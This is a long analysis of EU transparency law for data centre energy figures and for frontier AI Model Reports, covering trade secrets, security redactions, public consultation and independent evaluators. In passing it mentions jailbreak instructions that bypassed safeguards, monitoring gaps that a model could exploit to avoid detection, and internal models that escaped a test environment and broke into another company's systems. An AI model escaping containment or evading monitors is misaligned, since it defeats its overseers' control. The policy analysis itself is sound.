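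People close to the Commission gave Schmidt and Joyner a more practical reason, that operators might stop reporting if their figures became public. Yet by April 2026, after two years of promised secrecy, only 36 per cent of eligible data centres (around 770) had reported as the law required, and the Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data reliable. Perhaps even fewer would have reported without the confidentiality clause.

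In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the environment commissioner to delete the clause. The Commission was then revising the rules and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact, according to *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026).

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) was published on 21 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use* that, from the summer of 2027, a label will grade data centres from A to G on energy efficiency, water use and clean power. The label will give the public some information about individual sites for the first time under the scheme, but as ratios. A data centre that uses 10 megawatts for its computers and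 2 for cooling is as efficient by this measure as one that uses 100 and 20, although the larger one takes ten times as much power from the local grid.

### The complaint to the Compliance Committee

A week after the rating scheme came out, Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch non-profit newsroom, complained to the Compliance Committee about the secrecy of the underlying figures. Its reporters had requested the full set of indicators in all 27 member states, and a sample from the Commission. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) lists total energy consumption, drinking water, waste heat and refrigerants among the figures the reporters wanted.

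Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) accuses the Commission of breaching all three Aarhus rights. The newsroom argues that people cannot take a meaningful part in decisions about a data centre if the authorities hide how much strain it puts on the grid and the water supply. It also maintains that the Commission faced no technical obstacle to publishing actual consumption instead of ratios. That seems right, because the Commission must collect the consumption figures before calculating its totals.

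It is less certain whether the emissions rule applies. Charis Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, relied on it in a request to the Commission in February 2026. The Commission had refused an earlier request on grounds of commercial confidentiality, so Papaevangelou asked for figures on each Greek data centre with a number in place of its name. This was a sensible response to that objection, though readers might still be able to identify the centres in a country with few large ones.

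Papaevangelou argued that energy and water figures are environmental information and that the Court of Justice interprets "emissions" broadly. The first claim is sound for energy and probably for water. The second goes further than the pesticide judgments, because electricity and water entering a building are not releases into the environment. Waste heat leaving the building, or refrigerant leaking from its cooling system, would much more plausibly count as an emission. If only the heat and refrigerant figures qualify, the Commission would still have to weigh the rest individually, which the 2024 clause prevents.

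The Compliance Committee was due to decide in November 2026 whether the complaint is admissible, meaning whether the Committee will examine the case. A ruling on the substance can take years. The Committee also considers whether a complainant could have gone to court instead.

Even a favourable finding would not strike down the clause. Nobody can appeal against the Committee's findings, but they become an official interpretation of the treaty only once a meeting of the Convention's parties endorses them. Transparency International EU's *Where transparency protects the climate* reports five findings against the EU so far, all on public participation or access to justice, with two of the cases still open. A finding against the EU on access to information would therefore be the first.

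Meanwhile, outsiders are estimating figures that the authorities already have for many sites. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) presented estimates in *Revealed* on 3 December for about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries, based on planning documents, satellite images, operators' statements and other sources. They put the industry's current emissions at 17 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Some of the estimates for individual sites may well be wrong, but an operator would have to publish the real figures to prove it.

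### Who may see the AI Office's file

The European Commission has also adopted rules on access to the files it compiles when it considers fining an AI provider. The rules have been in force since 10 August 2026 and follow the pattern of competition law. Under Article 8 of its implementing regulation, the Commission opens the file only to the provider concerned, and only after sending it preliminary findings. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed.

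Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for the provider may read documents on the file without redactions, but must not tell even the provider what the documents contain. The Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises. If they take a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation, they have to inform the Commission. They cannot see the Commission's internal papers, and in exceptional cases it can withhold other documents from them too.

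Mothers for Peace sought similar access in the Diablo Canyon case. The Commission's rules give such access to a company facing a fine, because the company has a right to defend itself, but not to anyone representing the public.

Under Article 9, the Commission may not disclose documents it has obtained for formal proceedings "in so far as they contain business secrets or other confidential information". It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, provide a non-confidential version and describe every passage it has removed. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the company a week to object before deciding.

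Article 78 of the AI Act lacks this kind of test. But this test applies only to documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened, so it does not cover a Model Report that a provider files routinely.

Both sides could use these articles in a dispute over an access request. The requester could argue that the Commission knows how to separate secrets from the rest of a document. The Commission could reply that it has created a closed file with strict rules for the parties, the feature that persuaded the courts to accept presumptions in merger cases.

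### An imagined request for a Model Report

Suppose the association of hospitals asks the AI Office for the Model Report on the model that is very good at finding software flaws. The association qualifies because it is based in the EU, and it does not have to give a reason. The AI Office has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15. The Office must consult the provider unless it is already clear whether the report can be released, but the provider has no veto.

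If the AI Office examines the report individually, five of the exceptions in the access-to-documents regulation are likely to matter.

| Exception | What it might cover in a Model Report | Can an overriding public interest defeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public security | Ways round the safeguards, detailed results of weapons tests, defences against theft of the model | No |
| Privacy | Names of employees and outside testers | No |
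| Commercial interests | Training method, design of the model, development plans | Yes |
| Inspections, investigations and audits | Potentially the whole report | Yes |
| Decision-making | Material on a question the AI Office has not yet decided | Yes |

The EU courts give institutions wide discretion on public security. The AI Office would still have to explain how disclosure could cause harm, but if the explanation is plausible, the association cannot overcome it by arguing that the public needs the information more. The AI Office could probably use this exception to withhold the instructions testers used to make the model attack a network. It would have a weaker case for withholding the number of outside testers or the provider's general argument for releasing the model.

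The privacy exception should cost the association little, because the AI Office can delete names and release the text around them.

To refuse disclosure on the basis of commercial interests, the AI Office would have to identify how disclosure could harm the provider. Secrecy is easy to justify for a description of an unusual training method but harder for test results, especially if the provider has already published similar results in a system card. Anything the provider has published word for word is no longer secret. The AI Office could therefore begin by comparing the report with the system card, which would also show how much the system card leaves out.

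Whether the exception for investigations applies depends on what the AI Office has been doing. Providers file Model Reports routinely, so receiving one does not mean that an investigation is under way. In November 2023, before it opened its case against X, the Commission relied only on commercial interests. It later argued that it had to keep a risk report confidential from the day the report arrived so that it could decide whether to investigate. On that view, the exception would apply to every Model Report from the start. The formal requests for information in August 2026 make the argument somewhat easier for the AI Office, at least for the companies that received them.

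The decision-making exception applies only if disclosure would seriously undermine a decision the institution has yet to make. Once an authority has granted or refused consent for a chemical plant, this reason for secrecy loses much of its force. The AI Office never grants or refuses consent for a model. It supervises the model for as long as it is on the market, so it could claim at almost any time that something remains undecided.

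The last three exceptions give way to an overriding public interest, but the association would have trouble formulating one. If it says that everybody should know about the risks of powerful AI models, the Commission can cite the fisheries judgment and call this too general. If it says that its members need to protect their own computers, the Commission can answer, as it did in the X case, that this is a private interest. The association's best argument is probably that many hospitals run a particular kind of old software, that the model is good at attacking it, and that patients would suffer if the hospitals could not prepare. This argument is specific and concerns people far beyond the association's membership. But the association would have to know a good deal about the report's contents to make it convincingly.

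### Where the X case stops helping

The AI Office might never reach these questions, because it could apply a general presumption of confidentiality to Model Reports as a class. The entry for DSA procedures in Decision 2024/3080 does not cover these reports. The entry for authorisation proceedings does not cover them either, since nobody authorises the release of a model. The AI Office would need another basis, and the most obvious one is an analogy with competition cases, like the one the Commission drew for X.

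The Ombudsman's main reason for her finding, which the association would naturally cite, does not apply to AI. She concluded that a presumption was unreasonable because the DSA requires platforms to publish their risk reports, even during an investigation. X could not legitimately expect the Commission to keep a report entirely secret when the law required X to publish it. The AI Act does not require providers to publish their Model Reports, and it requires the Commission to keep confidential any information it obtains about systemic risk. A provider therefore has much better grounds than X had for expecting secrecy.

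The Code's public summary only partly fills this gap, because only signatories have to publish one, and only under certain conditions. The association could argue that a company which has agreed to publish summarised test results cannot treat the whole subject as secret. But the Commission could reply that the Code provides for a summary for the public and a full report for the AI Office, and that the association ignores this distinction by requesting the full report.

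The argument about cooperation is also stronger for the Commission than it was in the X case. Anjinho was not worried about platforms becoming less open, because the law compels them to supply the information. The AI Act also obliges providers to cooperate, and the Commission can now fine them. But much of the detail in a Model Report comes from the voluntary Code, and a provider that feared publication might leave the Code. The AI Office would then have to formally request the missing details.

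Some of the Ombudsman's reasoning does not depend on a duty to publish. Under the access-to-documents regulation, officials must assess commercial secrets for themselves, whoever wrote the document and even if the company says nothing. Her view that the risks of widely used technology are a public matter applies at least as well to AI models as to social networks. The Commission also conceded in the X case that the DSA and the access-to-documents regulation have equal status and that neither expressly overrides the other. Since the AI Act does not expressly override the regulation either, the association could ask the Commission to accept the same for Model Reports.

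Under current law, a general presumption of confidentiality for Model Reports looks easier to defend than the one for X's report, but it is far from certain to survive in court. The Commission's main difficulty is that companies file Model Reports as a routine part of putting a product on sale. In the competition cases, companies supply documents for a particular merger or suspected cartel, and the procedure ends with a decision. If the Commission can presume that a Model Report is confidential for as long as it supervises the product, the presumption no longer protects a particular procedure from interference.

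### Whether environmental law would help

The association could try to strengthen its request by arguing that the report contains environmental information. The Aarhus Regulation would then apply, but only to the passages that qualify, such as a provider's assessment of environmental risks or any figures on energy use. The AI Office would have to read the exceptions more narrowly for those passages. Someone outside the EU could also request these passages if ClientEarth is right that the new residence rule cannot apply to environmental information.

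The emissions rule would be more valuable because it would automatically override the commercial objection, but almost nothing in a Model Report seems to meet its conditions. If a criminal released a toxic gas that a model had helped to make, that would hardly be the normal use that the pesticide judgments require. A provider's estimate of the greenhouse gases from training the model is more likely to qualify, because those gases have actually been released. But the association wants information about attacks on hospital computers, which the emissions rule does not cover.

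If the AI Office refuses, the association has another 15 working days to ask the Commission to reconsider. After a second refusal, it can complain to the Ombudsman without a lawyer, or hire one and sue before the General Court. If the association wins, the court will annul the refusal but will not release the report. The Commission would have to examine the request again and could refuse it on other grounds. The provider might have replaced the model by then.

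## Do trade secrets and security hazards justify excluding the public?

The AI Office may well be legally entitled to refuse to give the hospital association a Model Report, but whether the law should allow this is a separate question. Companies, officials and some scholars give four reasons for keeping such reports confidential: rivals would copy the methods, attackers would learn what a model can do and where its safeguards are weak, providers would write less candidly, and lay readers could add little.

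Because the worries about candour and lay readers apply to every page, they would, if sound, do much more to justify the present arrangement than the worries about rivals and attackers, which concern particular passages.

### What rivals could copy

A company may spend years on a training method that a competitor could start using within weeks of reading a description. The European Union adopted the Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), to protect companies against this kind of loss. Its preamble notes that once a secret is public, its owner can never return to the earlier position. AI companies can add that disclosure might harm more than their profits. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's October assessment by saying that the missing information could speed up other developers, and some of those developers may be less careful than Anthropic.

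Much of a Model Report is hard to classify as a trade secret under the directive, which requires that information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be protected by reasonable steps. Under Article 2, information is secret only if people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily access it.

Other AI developers are the people who normally deal with the information in a Model Report. A testing technique that every large developer uses is therefore not secret, even if the public has never heard of it, and neither is a score that the provider has published in its system card. Article 3 also allows competitors to study or test a product that is on the market, unless a valid legal duty, such as a contractual one, prevents them, so they may be able to measure much of what a model can do on the day it goes on sale.

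Companies have a better argument from the definition's phrase "precise configuration and assembly", under which a collection of information can be secret even if people in the industry know each item in it. A Model Report shows how one provider combines its tests, risk tiers and safeguards. This is probably the only way the definition could cover a whole report, but a version without the training method, development plans and finer details of the tests would no longer reveal that collection.

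The condition on commercial value is hard to apply to bad news. Suppose a report records that the provider's AI agents worked for a week without monitoring. Customers might leave if they knew, so secrecy is worth money to the provider, and the preamble mentions harm to "business or financial interests". Under the same recital, however, the company should also have a legitimate interest in confidentiality. It is hard to see a legitimate interest in preventing customers from learning that a product is less safe than they think.

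Safeguards are also an unusual kind of trade secret, because if a rival copies a better way of blocking dangerous requests, the inventor loses an advantage but the public gets a second model that is harder to misuse. Under the Code's safety chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing methods for evaluating models. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) also expect other developers to learn from detailed public reports how evaluators find weaknesses.

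Providers can usually meet the requirement to take reasonable steps to keep the information secret. A provider can send trade secrets to the AI Office, which must keep them confidential, or show them to evaluators who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, without losing protection. But it loses protection if it delivers the full report through a public link, which the Code permits.

Unpublished training methods and plans for the next model normally pass the test. The reasons for releasing a model and the description of who made that decision normally fail it. Results from testing the model may pass or fail, depending on what the provider has already published and what a competitor could learn by using the model.

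Under Article 1 of the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, other laws may require a company to disclose even genuine trade secrets to the public for reasons of public interest, and Article 3 treats any disclosure that the law requires or allows as lawful. Parliament and the Council could therefore order providers to publish parts of their Model Reports without amending the directive. They have already overridden commercial secrecy for emissions. But the directive does not release officials from confidentiality duties in other laws, so the hospital association cannot use it to bypass Article 78 of the AI Act.

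Article 5 protects some people who disclose a secret without permission. Its four exceptions would work unevenly for a leaked Model Report:

- A journalist who published it could rely on freedom of expression and information.
- An employee who showed that the provider had given the AI Office false test results could rely on the exception for revealing wrongdoing, if the aim was to protect the general public interest.
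- An employee could pass a secret to workers' representatives if the representatives needed it to do their job.
- Someone who disclosed it to protect another "legitimate interest recognised by Union or national law" might also have a defence.

If the employee reveals that the provider's monitoring is weak but legal, there may be no wrongdoing to expose, and the employee would have to argue that protecting public safety is a legitimate interest under the last exception. A court might agree, since under the preamble trade secret remedies should not jeopardise public safety, but few people would want to risk their career on that. The exceptions are much better suited to disclosing scandals than the ordinary risks that make up most of a Model Report. In a statement published with the European Commission's text of the safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting asked for a whistleblower channel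 with more clarity about disclosing trade secrets.

### What attackers could learn

The security argument is harder to answer than the trade secrets argument because it does not depend on anyone's profits. A Model Report describes what a model could do if misused, how testers got it to do those things, and how the safeguards can fail. The Code accepts security as a ground for removing passages from the public summary. Developers make the same exception in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* quotes Anthropic's promise to publish key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details".

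That phrase could cover almost anything, since nearly every sentence in a safety report concerns something dangerous. A more useful test is how much a passage would add to what an attacker already knows or could easily find out.

The effects of publication differ for three passages in the report on the model that is good at finding software flaws. The first states that the model is unusually good at attacking an old type of hospital software. Criminals with access to the model can discover this by trying it, while the hospitals may not think to look, so publication probably helps the hospitals more than the criminals. The second reproduces the instructions that got the model to ignore its safeguards. Publishing them would give readers a working method, and outsiders don't need the exact words to understand that the safeguards failed. The third describes which activities inside the company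 its monitoring misses. An outsider could hardly discover this alone, and neither could a model trying to avoid detection, unless somebody published it where the model could read it.

The argument is therefore strongest for a provider's internal systems. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered some of them "highly non-obvious" without technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Publishing a description of such weaknesses before the company had fixed them would have given attackers information they lacked.

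Attackers can also combine facts that are harmless separately, so an official checking one passage at a time might miss the danger. The FBI made this point about a national database of worst-case chemical accidents. It also applies to Model Reports, especially now that an attacker can have an AI model read every published safety document in an afternoon. The sensible response is to compare each planned disclosure with what is already public rather than withhold everything, because nobody can reconstruct an attack from a risk rating and the name of an evaluator.

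When officials are unsure whether to release a passage, it makes sense to lean towards withholding it at first, because they can release it later but cannot undo a disclosure. This is a much weaker reason for never reviewing the passage again.

### A Model Report, sorted by sensitivity

The following table applies both tests to the contents that the Code requires. A real report would contain exceptions in almost every row.

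| Part of the report | Category | What could be published | What might need redaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture, training method and data | Commercially sensitive | The broad type of model and how it differs from earlier ones | Details that a competitor could use |
| Principles the model should follow and topics it should refuse | Safe to publish | All of it | Little or nothing |
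| System prompt | Mixed | Most of the instructions | Wording that helps people get round safeguards |
| Reasons for accepting the risks, and the safety margin | Safe to publish | The argument and its uncertainties | Sensitive evidence quoted in passing |
| Conditions under which those reasons would fail | Mixed | The conditions in general terms | Details that amount to instructions |
| How the provider decided, and whether outsiders influenced it | Safe to publish | The process and the result | Names of individual employees |
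| Estimates of each risk | Safe to publish | Ratings, ranges and confidence | Little or nothing |
| Scenarios of how harm could happen | Hazardous | The type of harm and who would suffer it | The steps |
| Test methods and results | Mixed | What the tests measured, how testers scored them, comparisons with people | Dangerous tasks and ways of drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Random samples from tests | Mixed | Samples from harmless tasks | Samples from weapons and cyberattack tests |
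| Safeguards and their limitations | Mixed | What each safeguard is for and how well it works | How to make it fail |
| Protection against theft of the model | Hazardous | The kinds of attacker the provider means to stop | The layout of the defences |
| Plans for the next six months | Commercially sensitive | New safeguards | New training techniques |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Mixed | Conclusions, and how much access the evaluators had | The same details as in the provider's own tests |
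| Choice of evaluators, or reasons for having none | Safe to publish | All of it | Little or nothing |
| Discoveries that could change AI risks more widely | Mixed | For example, that a model's reasoning has become harder to monitor | Techniques that make powerful models cheaper to train |

Every row contains something that can be published, including the rows on theft and attack scenarios. Commercial secrecy and security are good reasons for redaction, sometimes heavy, but they do not justify giving the public nothing, or only a summary that the provider has written separately. Under the Aarhus Convention, an authority with a similar mixture of harmless and sensitive pages would have to release whatever it could separate from the sensitive material.

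The parts of a model report that matter most for holding a provider to account are also among the easiest to publish. The provider can explain why it thought the model was safe enough, how sure it was and who made the decision without including any dangerous instructions.

The row on safeguards is more difficult. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading examples that the company had withheld from the public. Yet some examples of failed monitoring could help someone evade it, so the most informative passage in a report may also be the most dangerous. Publishing a general conclusion, such as "the monitoring missed some serious behaviour in our tests", would tell readers about the failure without showing them how to exploit it, but they would have to trust whoever wrote the conclusion.

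### Would providers write less candidly?

Engineers may be less candid if the public can read their reports. An engineer might admit to the AI Office that nobody fully understands why a safeguard works, but leave this out if journalists, competitors and lawyers for injured people were going to read it too. The Commission used a version of this argument when it refused to release X's risk report. Unlike the arguments about rivals and attackers, it could justify withholding the whole report, because the engineer cannot know in advance which admission will cause trouble.

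Charnock and colleagues warn that when outside evaluators work inside a company, employees may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Companies may also hesitate to hand over incident reports and board minutes, because a court might later compel their disclosure. If a few evaluators bound by confidentiality can make a company less open, publication could make it even less so.

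But much of a Model Report consists of test results and random samples from the tests, which leave a company little room to soften its account. The AI Office can compare the report with other documents, and the Commission can fine a company that misleads it. An incomplete answer breaches the rules whether or not the public will read it. EIA law likewise requires developers to describe a plant's harmful effects in a document they know their opponents will read.

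Anthropic's reports can support either side of this dispute. The company published a list of its own mistakes that EU law did not require it to publish, which suggests that a company can be candid in public. But the public version was much vaguer than the private one about Anthropic's estimate of how far AI had sped up its research. One could conclude that the public was missing something important, or that Anthropic would have used the vaguer wording in the private version too if it had expected to publish it, in which case METR would never have seen the estimate.

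Publication would probably make some passages more guarded, especially those that express doubt. That is a good reason to keep drafts, interview notes and internal messages confidential, so that staff can argue frankly before the company settles on an answer. It is a weaker reason to withhold the final report, in which the company states what it is prepared to defend.

### What could lay readers add?

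One argument for excluding the public is that most people cannot judge whether a test of a model's hacking abilities is any good, so a competent regulator serves them better than a technical document of several hundred pages. Söderlund (2025) supports this view in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University. She compares the information that EU technology laws provide to individuals and to oversight bodies, and argues that information for individuals remains relevant but enforcement depends above all on what reaches the authorities.

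Söderlund nevertheless wants citizens to remain the ultimate "governors" of the system. She warns that oversight will work only if authorities are independent of political and industry pressure, committed to enforcement and properly resourced. Citizens cannot easily tell whether an authority meets those conditions if both the reports and the authority's response to them are secret.

The AI Office also does not yet receive evidence that is easy to judge. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, finds biological risk evaluations hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological misuse. This would help the AI Office first, but it would also make it easier to extract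 a few figures that outsiders could compare without seeing the dangerous tests.

"The public" also includes experts. A hospital's network engineer, for example, is a lay person in AI but an expert in the systems that a model might attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025)* points to thousands of people willing to evaluate AI risks, far more than companies employ or contract, and cites their independence from developers as an advantage. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such independent evaluations. These evaluators mostly need access to the models, but knowing what the provider has already tested would let them avoid repeating those tests and see what the provider missed.

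The best evidence on public comment comes from environmental decisions. The US Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and the Food and Drug Administration asked for a review of whether, and under what conditions, participation works. In the resulting report, the National Research Council's *Public Participation in Environmental Assessment and Decision Making* (2008) addressed the complaint that participation slows decisions and can make them worse by involving people unfamiliar with the science. It concluded that participation, "when done correctly", improves the quality of federal agencies' environmental decisions and makes them more legitimate to the people affected, and therefore more likely to work in practice.

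The qualifier "when done correctly" is important. According to the review, as reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Participation in Environmental Decisionmaking*, agencies must be committed to using the process "to inform their actions", and the power to define the questions is critical. An agency that consults people for show can do lasting damage to its own position. The Society of Environmental Journalists reports a similar warning about token consultations, and the finding that the delays participation causes tend to be worth it.

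None of this proves that comments on a Model Report would make AI models safer. The National Research Council studied organised procedures for environmental assessment and decisions, many of them run by an agency that could change its decision. The AI Office does not decide whether a model goes on sale, so there may be nobody obliged to act on comments sent to it. AI also changes faster than the environmental matters the Council looked at. The Federation did think that the conclusions might, with some adjustments, apply to security policy, a related field that also involves many secrets.

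The review does undermine the general claim that involving people without scientific training makes technical decisions worse. A critic of participation in AI would need to show what is different about AI. Speed and secrecy are plausible differences, but difficulty alone is not, because pesticide toxicology is difficult too.

### Asking the public how much risk is acceptable

The public can also help answer whether a company should release a model, a question no test can settle. Evaluators might estimate that the model gives an amateur a one in a thousand chance of carrying out an attack that used to require an expert. But the decision to release it also depends on who would be hurt, what benefits the model brings, and how much caution people want when they are unsure.

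Providers currently decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable when they define their own risk tiers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that a safety threshold should rest on a trade-off that society has accepted, and that current efforts to govern AI largely fail to discuss one. It refers to the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, on the question "How safe is safe enough?" It argues that without an accepted answer, AI developers can use the vocabulary of safety engineering while measuring themselves against thresholds that nobody can verify.

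Specialists have not settled the matter either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management (2026)* lists how to define acceptance criteria tied to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and names affected members of the public among those who should work on it. Discussions so far have involved a narrower group. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, for example, drew on a roundtable and a workshop with representatives of academia, industry, civil society and government.

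Surveys suggest that the public might choose a stricter limit than companies do. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would not accept even a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Only 23 per cent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

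These answers do not give a risk threshold for a particular model. The figure in Noetel's title compares the safety record of air travel with forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2100, which requires many assumptions. In practice, nobody offers respondents a ten-year delay with known consequences, and no Model Report will present such a simple choice. Australians' views may also differ from Europeans'. Still, a provider that claims the public would accept its level of risk has to explain why people who are asked directly seem to want a much lower one.

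People may change their views once they hear the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after the talk. Shifts in perceived risk, confidence and priorities varied with how familiar people already were with the subject. The audience chose to attend, so it was not a representative sample of the public, and a different speaker might have moved it in another direction. But the survey is a reason to prefer a consultation that gives people information and time to discuss it, rather than a quick poll.

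Such a consultation would need very little sensitive information. The hospital association could comment on whether a provider should release a model that makes attacks on old software much easier, provided that hospitals get three months' warning. It could also comment on how sure the provider should be that its safeguards work, or whether vetted security companies should get the model first. To answer, it would need a description of the possible harm, the estimated risk with its uncertainty, and the expected benefits, but not the instructions that got past the safeguards. The Seveso rules already let people comment without having read the full safety report.

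A public consultation on risk tiers would fit the Code's existing schedule. Each signatory's general framework describes its tiers, and the Code requires the signatory to estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Signatories must also reassess the framework at least every 12 months. A yearly consultation could therefore take place before a model reached the next tier, and would not have to be repeated for every update of a Model Report. The framework must already state whether and how outsiders influence decisions to proceed, so a provider could introduce such a consultation now. Making it compulsory would require changing the Code and, to bind companies that have not signed it, probably the Act.

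Consulting the public would have drawbacks. Business associations have more staff to answer consultations than patients' groups do, as the responses on speeding up EIAs showed. People might reject every risk they are asked about, or accept one that experts consider reckless. A provider that wrote the questions could easily choose one with an obvious answer, such as whether people want AI to cure cancer, and report that they do. The National Research Council's warning about who defines the questions is a good argument for having the AI Office or another public body write them.

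A consultation on thresholds also cannot replace disclosure. If people agree on a limit but never see the estimate for a particular model, they cannot tell whether the provider has kept to it.

Martino Lena's proposed public list of judgement calls would help, because people can only challenge a choice once they know somebody made it. She thinks the AI Office could draft a first version from documents that are already public.

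### Between full publication and a closed file

Redaction tempts a company to hide embarrassing passages as well as dangerous ones, because readers cannot tell which kind has been removed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks (2025)* notes that readers may suspect that redactions are arbitrary or meant to hide unfavourable findings. Even when this suspicion is wrong, it can do harm, because an honest company cannot disprove it without revealing the passage.

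Charnock and colleagues propose that independent evaluators with extensive access to a developer publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control over them. The developer could check the text for errors and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions. The proposal follows limits that Dario Amodei has suggested for Anthropic, under which the company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

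"Commercially sensitive" is still a broad category, and current practice is looser than the proposal. In July and August 2026, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their report explains the significance of the redactions, but OpenAI had the right to redact any information that was not already public, apart from an agreed description of the work and its terms. Readers may learn even less about other audits. According to *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)*, public reporting of outside audits is inconsistent, and system cards often mention evaluators only in general terms.

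Independent checks cost money and take up the time of the few people qualified to do them. Evaluators who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and imposing a waiting period before they can work for the company or its competitors. However, rotation loses some of the knowledge that made the evaluators useful. Some agreements might contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. Such a clause would bring in hesitant companies, but the public would be least likely to hear about the worst results.

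The AI Office could do part of this check without an on-site inspection, because it receives the full report and can read the public summary. It could publish a sentence stating whether the summary omits anything that would change a reasonable reader's view of the risks. Its staff would need time to compare the two texts, and a wrong answer would embarrass both the Office and the provider. The Office would also have to word the sentence carefully to respect its duty of confidentiality.

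Giving reasons for each redaction takes less work. A provider could mark where it removed text, how much it removed, and whether the reason was commercial or security-related. California already has a rule of this kind. A label could occasionally reveal sensitive information, for instance if a security redaction appeared under a heading that named a particular safeguard, but a broader heading would usually prevent this. The more serious limitation is that the public cannot check the reasons, so labels work best when an independent reader has seen the redacted text.

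Some secrets also need protection only for a time. According to the preamble to the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, measures against unlawful use should last long enough to remove the commercial advantage gained from it, which implies that the advantage can end. A training method may be very valuable in the month a model launches and worth very little after two newer models have replaced it. A weakness in a safeguard becomes less dangerous once the provider has fixed it, as long as the same trick does not work on other models. The Code already applies this idea to independent evaluators' findings, whose publication a provider can delay but not normally prevent.

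Delayed release would suit commercially sensitive passages and repaired weaknesses, but information about making weapons stays dangerous. Delay would also deprive hospitals of a warning they need while criminals can still use the model. A sensible rule would require publishing the existence and seriousness of a risk at once, and the technical details when they no longer help an attacker. Somebody would have to schedule reviews of the withheld details, or the delay would become permanent.

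A few outsiders could still read passages that must stay secret. The American reading rooms admitted anyone with identification, which would be too open for the most dangerous parts of a Model Report. Charnock and colleagues describe tighter controls for evaluators inside a company, including background checks, company laptops, records of what they open and limits on what they can take away. Other industries have gone further. Each American nuclear power station, for example, has at least two resident government inspectors. The CEOs of Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting independent evaluators with employee-like access.

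Evaluators of this sort mostly come from specialised research organisations, and they may not ask what a hospital or a trade union would ask. The AI Office could let hospitals, unions and similar groups nominate a qualified person to read the relevant passages under the same conditions. That person could confirm that the provider had tested attacks on old hospital software, or object that it had not. But the nominee could not explain the evidence to the hospitals, which would have to decide how far to trust their colleague's judgement. Officials might also treat access for a few approved readers as a substitute for publishing what anyone could safely read.
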